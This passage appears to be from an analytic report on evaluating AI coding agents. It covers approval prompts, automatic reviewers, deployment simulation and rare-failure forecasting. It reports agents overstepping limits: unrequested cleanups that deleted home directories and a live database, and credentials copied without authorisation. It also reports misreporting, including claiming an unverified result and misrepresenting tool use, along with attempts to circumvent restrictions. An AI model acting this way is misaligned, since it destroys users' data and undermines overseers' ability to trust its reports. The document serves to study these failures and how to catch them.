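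Reviewers did better in two other controlled studies. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these. About a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, and about a third approved permanently deleting an old timesheet.

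Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call many travellers would be happy with. An action that the user knowingly approves is authorised, even if the original task didn't include it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the wording of an approval prompt affects reviewers' decisions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has built the attachment from raw invoices. A prompt to approve sending `report.csv` to the approved auditor looks harmless. Reviewers approved 55% of forbidden requests when they saw ordinary prompts like this one, and 24% when the prompt also restated the user's original limit and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps.

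| Study | Reviewers | How common harmful or unrequested actions were | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of the prompts | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 prompts | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence spelled out | 20 volunteers | Half of the prompts | 76% |

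People may catch more bad requests when they are common. Bad requests are rare in real work, so Anthropic's figure is probably closest to a tired programmer's catch rate. But the three studies also used different tasks and different kinds of harm, so we can't isolate the effect of rarity by comparing them.

With the better prompts, however, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, reviewers reported a much heavier workload, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Most of the safety gain came from showing reviewers more information. Hossain and colleagues couldn't establish that summarising the consequence worked better than listing the same facts in order.

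A reviewer who sees only the text of a command sometimes can't tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to remove a project's temporary files and rebuild it. What `clean` deletes depends on another file in the project. In one workspace the command removes only files that the project can regenerate, and in another it removes the source code and its history.

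People also tend not to know how well they are reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. They readily identified errors that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three permission systems, including one in which they set their own standing rules and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

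### When people stop reviewing

Users can also turn the prompts off. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them had switched from approving each step to watching the work. Watching can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it would rarely stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

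Trust is only one possible reason for the change. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information, and some reports fell into both groups. Without knowing how many sessions without damage used the same settings, we can't tell how much skipping the prompts raises the risk.

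A product could ask for approval less often, giving people more time for each decision. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its public interface, an agent that asked only about those would interrupt once every 125 actions. But the product would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and the `make clean` example shows why that can be difficult.

### Automatic reviewers

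A model can also review actions in place of a person. Anthropic's auto mode sends most shell commands to a classifier, a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and decides whether the user authorised the next step. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It missed nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

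In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode let through 81% of unsafe actions, partly because it doesn't check edits to files inside the project.

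OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user about only three. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overstepping.

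Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had given its 1,053 testers. Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the risk of the work, and the percentages don't show how many sessions of each kind were never flagged.

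In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He would rather give agents no access to data or tools that can cause harm.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. The earlier figures on approval habits therefore predate the current default.

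### The same agent with different reviewers

Suppose an agent meets a hazard in 10,000 episodes and attempts an unsafe act in 2% of them, for 200 attempts. The table shows how many go through if the product always asks for confirmation and if it asks 93% of the time, which is Sol's score for general confirmations. All other figures are invented.

| Unsafe acts the reviewer catches when asked | Harmful acts if the product always asks | Harmful acts if it asks 93% of the time |
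|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 33 |
| 30% | 140 | 144 |
| None | 200 | 200 |

The number of harmful acts is 200 × (1 − share asked about × share caught). A sandbox without a reviewer would measure a 2% rate for this agent in every row, although the harm varies tenfold. Asking about a larger share of harmful acts helps most when the reviewer is attentive. With a reviewer who catches 30%, it would prevent only four of the 144 harmful acts.

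Human approval can also make the agent that attempts more unsafe acts the less harmful one. If one agent attempts unsafe acts in 200 episodes and its reviewer catches 30% of them, it will do harm in 140. If a second agent attempts them in 400 episodes but its reviewer catches 90%, it will do harm in only 40.

### Testing the person and the agent together

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that evaluators should measure the reliability of people and AI together. In Radpour's example, a person in a laboratory notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss a hazard only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so even a mediocre assistant makes the laboratory safer. With approval prompts, the person checks the agent instead, but the reasoning is similar because a harmful action happens only if the agent attempts it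 and the person approves it.

Radpour acknowledges that the calculation fails if both tend to miss the same things, which Anthropic's experiment lets us check. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People would have caught about 16 of those if their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, but they caught only six. Adding a typical tester to auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

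A reviewer who works well with one agent may also add little to another. Tenten, a site for developers, reports figures from OpenAI's internal test of unintended behaviour during computer use:

| Model | Unintended behaviour alone | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Automatic review cut Sol's rate of unintended behaviour by about 80%, but Astra's by only 25%, from 2.4% to 1.8%. Astra's remaining mistakes may have been harder to recognise, though the fall could also be due to chance. An evaluator who measured the reviewer with Sol and assumed the same 80% reduction for Astra would predict a rate of about 0.5%, less than a third of the measured rate.

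Wu and colleagues also tested an agent and its reviewer together, running the same model on 682 SABER tasks with different automatic approval systems. With the six existing systems, between 14.8% and 21.2% of tasks had a harmful outcome. The rate was 6.7% with the researchers' own system, which runs each command in a reversible copy of the workspace and evaluates its actual effects. Some tasks involve attacks, so these aren't mishap rates, but they show how much the choice of reviewer can matter when the agent stays the same.

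Human reviewers are harder to include because their habits vary so much. Some read every command, some start approving everything partway through the day, and others have turned the prompts off, so a single figure for agent and reviewer together wouldn't describe any of them accurately. Anthropic argues that an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release can't fully capture it. It also opposes requiring people to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

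This is a good objection to publishing one combined rate, but evaluators can still test people and agents together. They could report separate results for an agent with no reviewer, with the product's automatic reviewer, and with human reviewers who have already answered 50 harmless approval prompts. A company could then use the result from the setup closest to how its own staff work.

Evaluators could save reviewers' time by collecting unsafe attempts from ordinary sandbox runs and inserting them into human sessions, much as Anthropic did. In the example above, people would judge 200 attempts instead of reviewing 10,000 episodes. That would measure how often people refuse, but not what the agent does next. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent found another route after four of the seven refusals. Those routes were safer, but an agent that looks for a workaround after a refusal could still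 cause the harm, and only a test that continues after the refusal would detect it.

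## Can real usage data forecast misbehaviour before release?

Deployment simulation takes its test situations from recent user requests, in the same proportions. Its rates are therefore meant to forecast real frequencies, and developers can check those forecasts after release. OpenAI has tested the method mainly on chat, where the model can't take actions such as deleting a database.

### From old conversations to a forecast

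Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X. Williams and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of messages that users recently sent to Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. X answers the last message.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks every answer against a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of answers that show each one is the forecast, which the researchers freeze along with the grader's instructions.
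5. If OpenAI releases X, the researchers run the same grader on X's real answers and compare the rates.

The method simulates only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to that answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues score a forecast by its symmetric multiplicative error, the larger of forecast ÷ real rate and real rate ÷ forecast. If the real rate is 20 per 100,000 answers, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both wrong by a factor of two. Ratios suit rare behaviours better than differences do, because a forecast that is too low by 10 per 100,000 is a small error if the real rate is 300 but a large one if the real rate is 11.

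### Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which 11 concern content, such as harassment, and nine concern conduct, mostly forms of dishonesty such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect, but froze those for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes.

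They compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the simulation's five extra correct predictions concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no violations from any model and so could not predict a direction.

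A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%), so the simulation's advantage is much smaller than it is for large changes alone.

The correlation between the forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's was about as accurate as the simulation. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.87 for the old rates and 0.88 for the simulation, with a median error of about 1.5 times for both. A forecast of no change should correlate strongly with the outcome because the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000,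 and behaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next.

### A tie with "no change"

Williams and colleagues' main preregistered test was whether the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. It didn't (p = 0.66), although it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9, where the rate changed less and assuming no change was therefore a good guess.

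The table shows three of its better forecasts and three of its worse ones, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stating facts the model doubts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
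| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which no forecast based on the old rates could have done. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking 21-fold. In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected calculator hacking to almost disappear, but it tripled.

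Williams and colleagues filed their first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly beat either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The simulation did beat the difficult prompts in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but that analysis includes corrections the team made after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count it as confirmation, even though the corrections made the simulation look worse.

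### Environment and conversation mix

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, the researchers ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

*forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ second simulation) × (second simulation ÷ real rate)*

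The first factor reflects only the change in conversations, because both simulations use the same model and environment, and the second reflects only the environment. Suppose the forecast is 12, the second simulation gives 8, and the real rate is 24. The old conversations made the forecast 1.5 times too high and the environment made it three times too low, so the forecast is half the real rate. Because such errors can partly cancel, a forecast may be accurate even when the simulation is poor.

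For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5 times, so the environment accounts for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold miss. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports a median environment error of only 1.2 times for GPT-5.5. But the simulation had changed so much by then that OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 at release.

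The error from the conversation mix was small when GPT-5.4 replaced a similar model in the same product, but it may not stay small after a bigger change. When Codex moved from cloud containers to users' own computers in 2025, for example, replaying older sessions would not have revealed the risk to home directories, because those sessions could not have contained any. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to such a jump in what a model can do. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, because misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next.

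### Misbehaviour that nobody had listed

Simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that no test designer thought of, because users supply the situations and the audit looks for anything unusual. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the check.

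For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. If the audit would detect any type that occurred at least ten times, as the researchers assumed, this rules out new types that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers.

### Simulating an agent's tools

The researchers checked their forecasts against real outcomes only for chat. They left out Codex, the OpenAI API, business accounts and conversations with attached files. None of the 20 categories covers deleting data or spending money. The median error of 1.5 times is therefore no evidence that the method can forecast agent mishaps as accurately.

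Agents are harder to simulate because giving an unreleased model live tools would be dangerous, and the files and services will often have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues therefore have another language model generate the tools' responses, as in ToolEmu, but with four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model repeats a call, the simulator can return the recorded result. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matters because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.
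- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator keeps a copy in a container and can run commands there if they don't need the network.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** These come from other sessions and show what a tool usually returns.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a real request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

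The PocketOS deletion began with a credential mismatch, which a recording of the session would have preserved. Such a recording becomes less useful once the new model acts differently from the original agent. If the original agent had stopped at the mismatch and the new model instead sent a deletion request to the hosting company, the recording would contain no reply to that request, and the simulator would have to make one up.

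The researchers tested these aids on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each session with simulated tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated versions in random order and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

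The researchers refined the simulator against this same judge over eight rounds, though they also strengthened the judge as they went. Both were based on GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same weaknesses. A tool response can also look convincing without leading the agent to misbehave at the right rate. The researchers checked the rate more directly by having GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions. OpenAI describes the resulting misbehaviour rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't compare this forecast with what GPT-5.5 did after release.

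Even an accurate forecast for OpenAI's employees might not hold for its customers, whose projects, permissions and backups are different. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes another limit, in a project that screened customer-service agents in simulation before release. The screening ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls. But it replaced every tool that could change something with a stand-in, so it didn't test lasting changes or side effects. Similarly, a simulated Codex session can show that an agent sends a deletion request, but not whether the hosting company could restore the data.

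OpenAI has kept using the method for agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on forecasts from internal Codex traffic. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks and flagged about half as many cases of severe misbehaviour for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

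The samples for agents are smaller. If 120,000 simulated sessions contained no deletions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 40,000, by the rule of three. Rough estimates of the July 2026 deletion rate ranged from 1 in 16 million episodes to 1 in 8,000. At 1 in 8,000, the simulation would be expected to contain about 15 deletions. At 1 in 1.6 million, it would have a 93% chance of containing none.

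Researchers have tried to forecast such failures by looking at how close a model comes to them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers vary. A prompt that gets a safe answer today may have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance, *p*, the prompt's elicitation probability, and convert it to a score:

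*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above *ψ* is often close to a straight line:

ln(share above *ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the much larger number of prompts expected after release. Along the line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it would shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a *p* of about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%), and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%).

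Most tests of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That may be enough to distinguish a remote risk from an urgent one, but an insurer would need more precision. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, and both sets of prompts came from the same source.

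Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail badly with prompts from real users. They used prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

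This can happen when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, much like the iCloud placeholders in the Claude Cowork case. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that a better forecasting formula can't fix this, so they train the model to make its worst failures follow the line. In their two main settings, a password game and a simple grid world with traps, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

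### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to provoke the failure deliberately and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This is called importance sampling:

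*estimated rate = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version)*

Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

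They also found that innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the risk when another user words the same request differently. Deployment simulation has the same problem, because its sample includes only a few of the ways people might phrase a dangerous instruction.

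In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) present a method meant to forecast events such as the deletion of a production database. They adjust the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely, and have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. But they worked with small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and their rarest events were particular words or word fragments appearing in short texts. For events with probabilities below one in ten million, estimates for the smaller model were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs.

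Long agent runs make importance sampling much harder, because the correction multiplies at every token (the word fragments a model generates). If the altered model made each token just 1% more likely than the original did, the correction after 10,000 tokens would be a factor of about 10⁴³. A few runs with unusual weights could determine the whole estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift their computing budget towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for the rare event.

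These methods mostly estimate what a model might do with a given input, while usage data can show how often that input occurs. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. For example, a forecaster could simulate only the recorded coding sessions in which the agent could reach a working production password, then multiply the measured rate of misbehaviour by the share of all sessions that fit this description. The forecaster would need a reliable way to find those sessions, and could find them only for hazards that somebody had thought to search for.

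## What did OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol predict, and what happened?

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best-documented case of a scripted test, a deployment simulation and real mishaps all involving the same model. OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July 2026. About two weeks earlier, when few customers had access, OpenAI warned in a preview of the system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did. Users began losing files within days of the general release.

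### The forecasts

The destructive-actions test, which checks whether a coding agent overwrites a user's work, showed a small decline. OpenAI also reported a stricter score, which counts a run as a success only if the agent preserves the user's data and completes the task correctly.

| Model | Spared the user's data | Spared the data and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
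| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these are shares of runs, Sol overwrote data in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%. In the runs that left the data intact, Sol completed the task about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5, which offset Sol's extra overwriting in the stricter score. Someone who read only that score, in the last column, would have expected no change.

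OpenAI described Sol's 0.83 as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's score. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the preview card, called the test "a scary place to see performance going backwards". Distinguishing a five-point gap from chance would take about 380 runs of each model, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it ran. GPT-5.5 may also have had a cautionary prompt that Sol lacked.

The simulation of coding work inside OpenAI was a clearer warning. GPT-5.5 and Sol each continued the same partial sessions, and a monitoring model graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 is behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI never saw this from Sol. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw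 "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol.

That agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the simulation can predict behavior before real use begins. Some of the partial sessions came from employees' work with a pre-final version of Sol, so real use had already begun when OpenAI ran at least part of the simulation.

The monitor may also have exaggerated the increase, because it relied on the models' reasoning to identify misbehaviour. In a separate test, OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, and cautioned that this made destructive behaviour easier to see but not necessarily more common. The monitor could have flagged Sol more often in the simulation for the same reason, although the two models' reasoning was about equally revealing on average across OpenAI's tests.

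The card calls the absolute rates low but gives them only in a chart. Mowshowitz read the chart as showing level 3 circumvention of restrictions in about 0.25% of tasks, or one in 400, and did not consider that rate low.

OpenAI's simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, predicted that Sol would misrepresent whether it had finished its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. A developer who simulated only chat would have expected Sol to behave better than GPT-5.5.

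The card also describes three incidents from OpenAI's own use of Sol:

- In the case described earlier, Sol ran a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines that the user hadn't named.
- When a remote job couldn't read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden stores of credentials, copied access tokens to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the work running, but hadn't authorised it to move credentials.
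- Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't.

OpenAI shared information about internal incidents with METR before the release. METR (2026) wrote that these incidents included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or to circumvent restrictions. METR's statement doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI supplied the information.

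OpenAI warned that the simulation did not directly measure safety outside the company, because customers use the model differently. Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's advice to supervise Sol's coding work, arguing that users increasingly don't and that the purpose of an agent is to make supervision unnecessary.

### Three users' losses

Matt Shumer lost most of his home directory on 10 July, the day after the release. According to the AI Incident Database, he was running Codex in Ultra mode, which lets the model start subagents, helper agents that each do part of the job. During a cleanup, a subagent that was meant to review the work got the path to his home directory wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. It deleted a large number of files before Shumer stopped it.

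Bruno Lemos had asked for seed data, a small set of sample records for testing an app on his own computer. The agent produced it and ran the project's tests, then started a cleanup that nobody had requested. The AI Incident Database gives the command as `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and every table that refers to it. The project's test settings contained the address of the live database, so the command emptied the real tables.

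eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Sol completed Joey Kudish's task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. Sol passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory.

| User | What the agent was doing | Why it hit the wrong target | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer | Cleaning up | A subagent got a path wrong | Files reportedly lost |
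| Lemos | Cleaning up after tests | The test settings led to the live database | An hour-old manual backup |
| Kudish | Cleaning up after the task | A subagent received a wrong path | Backups |

The details of the first two recoveries come from *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), which also reports that the agent couldn't restore Lemos's database itself. All three accounts rest mainly on users' posts and screenshots.

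### OpenAI's explanation and fixes

In a 16 July post that Willison (2026) quotes, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained how Sol had deleted home directories while running with full access and no protections. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

`$HOME` is an environment variable that holds the path to the user's home directory, where many programs keep their settings. An agent that wants to test a program without disturbing those settings can temporarily point `$HOME` at an empty folder and delete that folder afterwards. This can go wrong if, for example, the change applied to only one earlier command. `$HOME` would then point to the real home directory again by the time the agent cleaned up, and deleting `$HOME` would erase the user's files.

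This explanation fits Shumer's loss and perhaps Kudish's. eWeek reports that Shumer acknowledged using full access. The explanation doesn't fit Lemos's loss, because his agent emptied a database through a badly configured test. A workspace sandbox with no network access would also have helped Lemos, by keeping an agent on his computer from reaching the live database.

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that Sottiaux called the behaviour undesirable even when users had switched off the protections. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) lists the planned measures: new standing instructions for the model, more encouragement for users to choose safer permission settings, and further safeguards in the scaffold. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent*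 (2026) reported that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it.

All of these measures change Codex rather than the model. They could make deletions rarer without changing Sol's score on tests run outside Codex, and a company that runs Sol in its own software wouldn't benefit from them. Checking the target of a file deletion might not have helped Lemos, because the harmful command went to a database.

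### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Kind of failure | Direction | Mechanism | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive-actions test | Partly, a user's lost work | Slightly worse | No | No |
| The same test, with task success | Partly | No change | No | No |
| Simulation of internal coding | Yes, deleting important data | Worse | Partly | Not for customers |
| Written examples | Yes, cleaning up the wrong target | None given | Partly | None given |

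The written example of the virtual machines most resembled the later failures. In that incident and in all three July losses, Sol was cleaning up when it destroyed something the user wanted to keep. The destructive-actions test covers a narrower case, in which the agent has to work around a user's changes to a project, so an agent could pass it every time and still delete a home directory after finishing the job.

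None of the July reports described here matches the card's other two examples. Customers may still have experienced them, but a user who would notice a missing home directory may never learn that an agent used a credential without permission or invented a result.

OpenAI had predicted part of what went wrong. The card attributed misbehaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness and to the assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. That would explain why Sol started cleanups that Lemos and Kudish hadn't requested, but not why the commands hit the wrong targets. The OECD's automatically generated record attributes the problem to the model's misreading of instructions and permissions, while Sottiaux described a plain error. Both can be true of the same deletion, since the agent may take an action it wasn't asked to take and then make a mistake in carrying it out.

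A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is better suited to catching deliberate violations than mistakes. A decision to ignore a restriction may appear in the reasoning, but if the agent has confused two folders, its reasoning would describe the wrong folder as the right one. The card counts carelessness as misaligned behaviour, but a monitor could easily miss a careless command if the reasoning before it looked sensible. OpenAI's description of the simulation also doesn't mention subagents, which were involved in at least two of the July losses.

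The simulation was of little use for forecasting how often customers would lose files, as OpenAI had warned. OpenAI later measured a level 3 rate of 0.135% for Sol on internal tasks. At the 80 million weekly customer episodes assumed earlier, that rate would give about 108,000 level 3 actions a week, whereas Sottiaux had investigated "a handful" of reported deletions. The two numbers are compatible because level 3 includes much besides deletion and many users don't report what happens to them, but nobody could have derived the number of lost home directories from the level 3 rate.

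### More deletions or more attention?

Wider use and publicity could have produced the July reports even if Sol was no more destructive than earlier models. Codex had gained so many users since February that deletions would have multiplied even at a constant rate per user. Shumer's post then reached millions of people and may have prompted some of them to report similar losses.

Codex users had also reported mass deletions before Sol existed. In March 2026, a GPT-5.4 user posted *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, which describes files disappearing from a project, the desktop and other folders while Codex had full access. The user called it "another confirmed case" of an issue someone else had reported.

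Lemos, by contrast, wrote that no other model had ever done this to him. Сизов (2026) quotes him in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* but cautions that a few such accounts are not statistical proof, since many other things can make an AI system go wrong.

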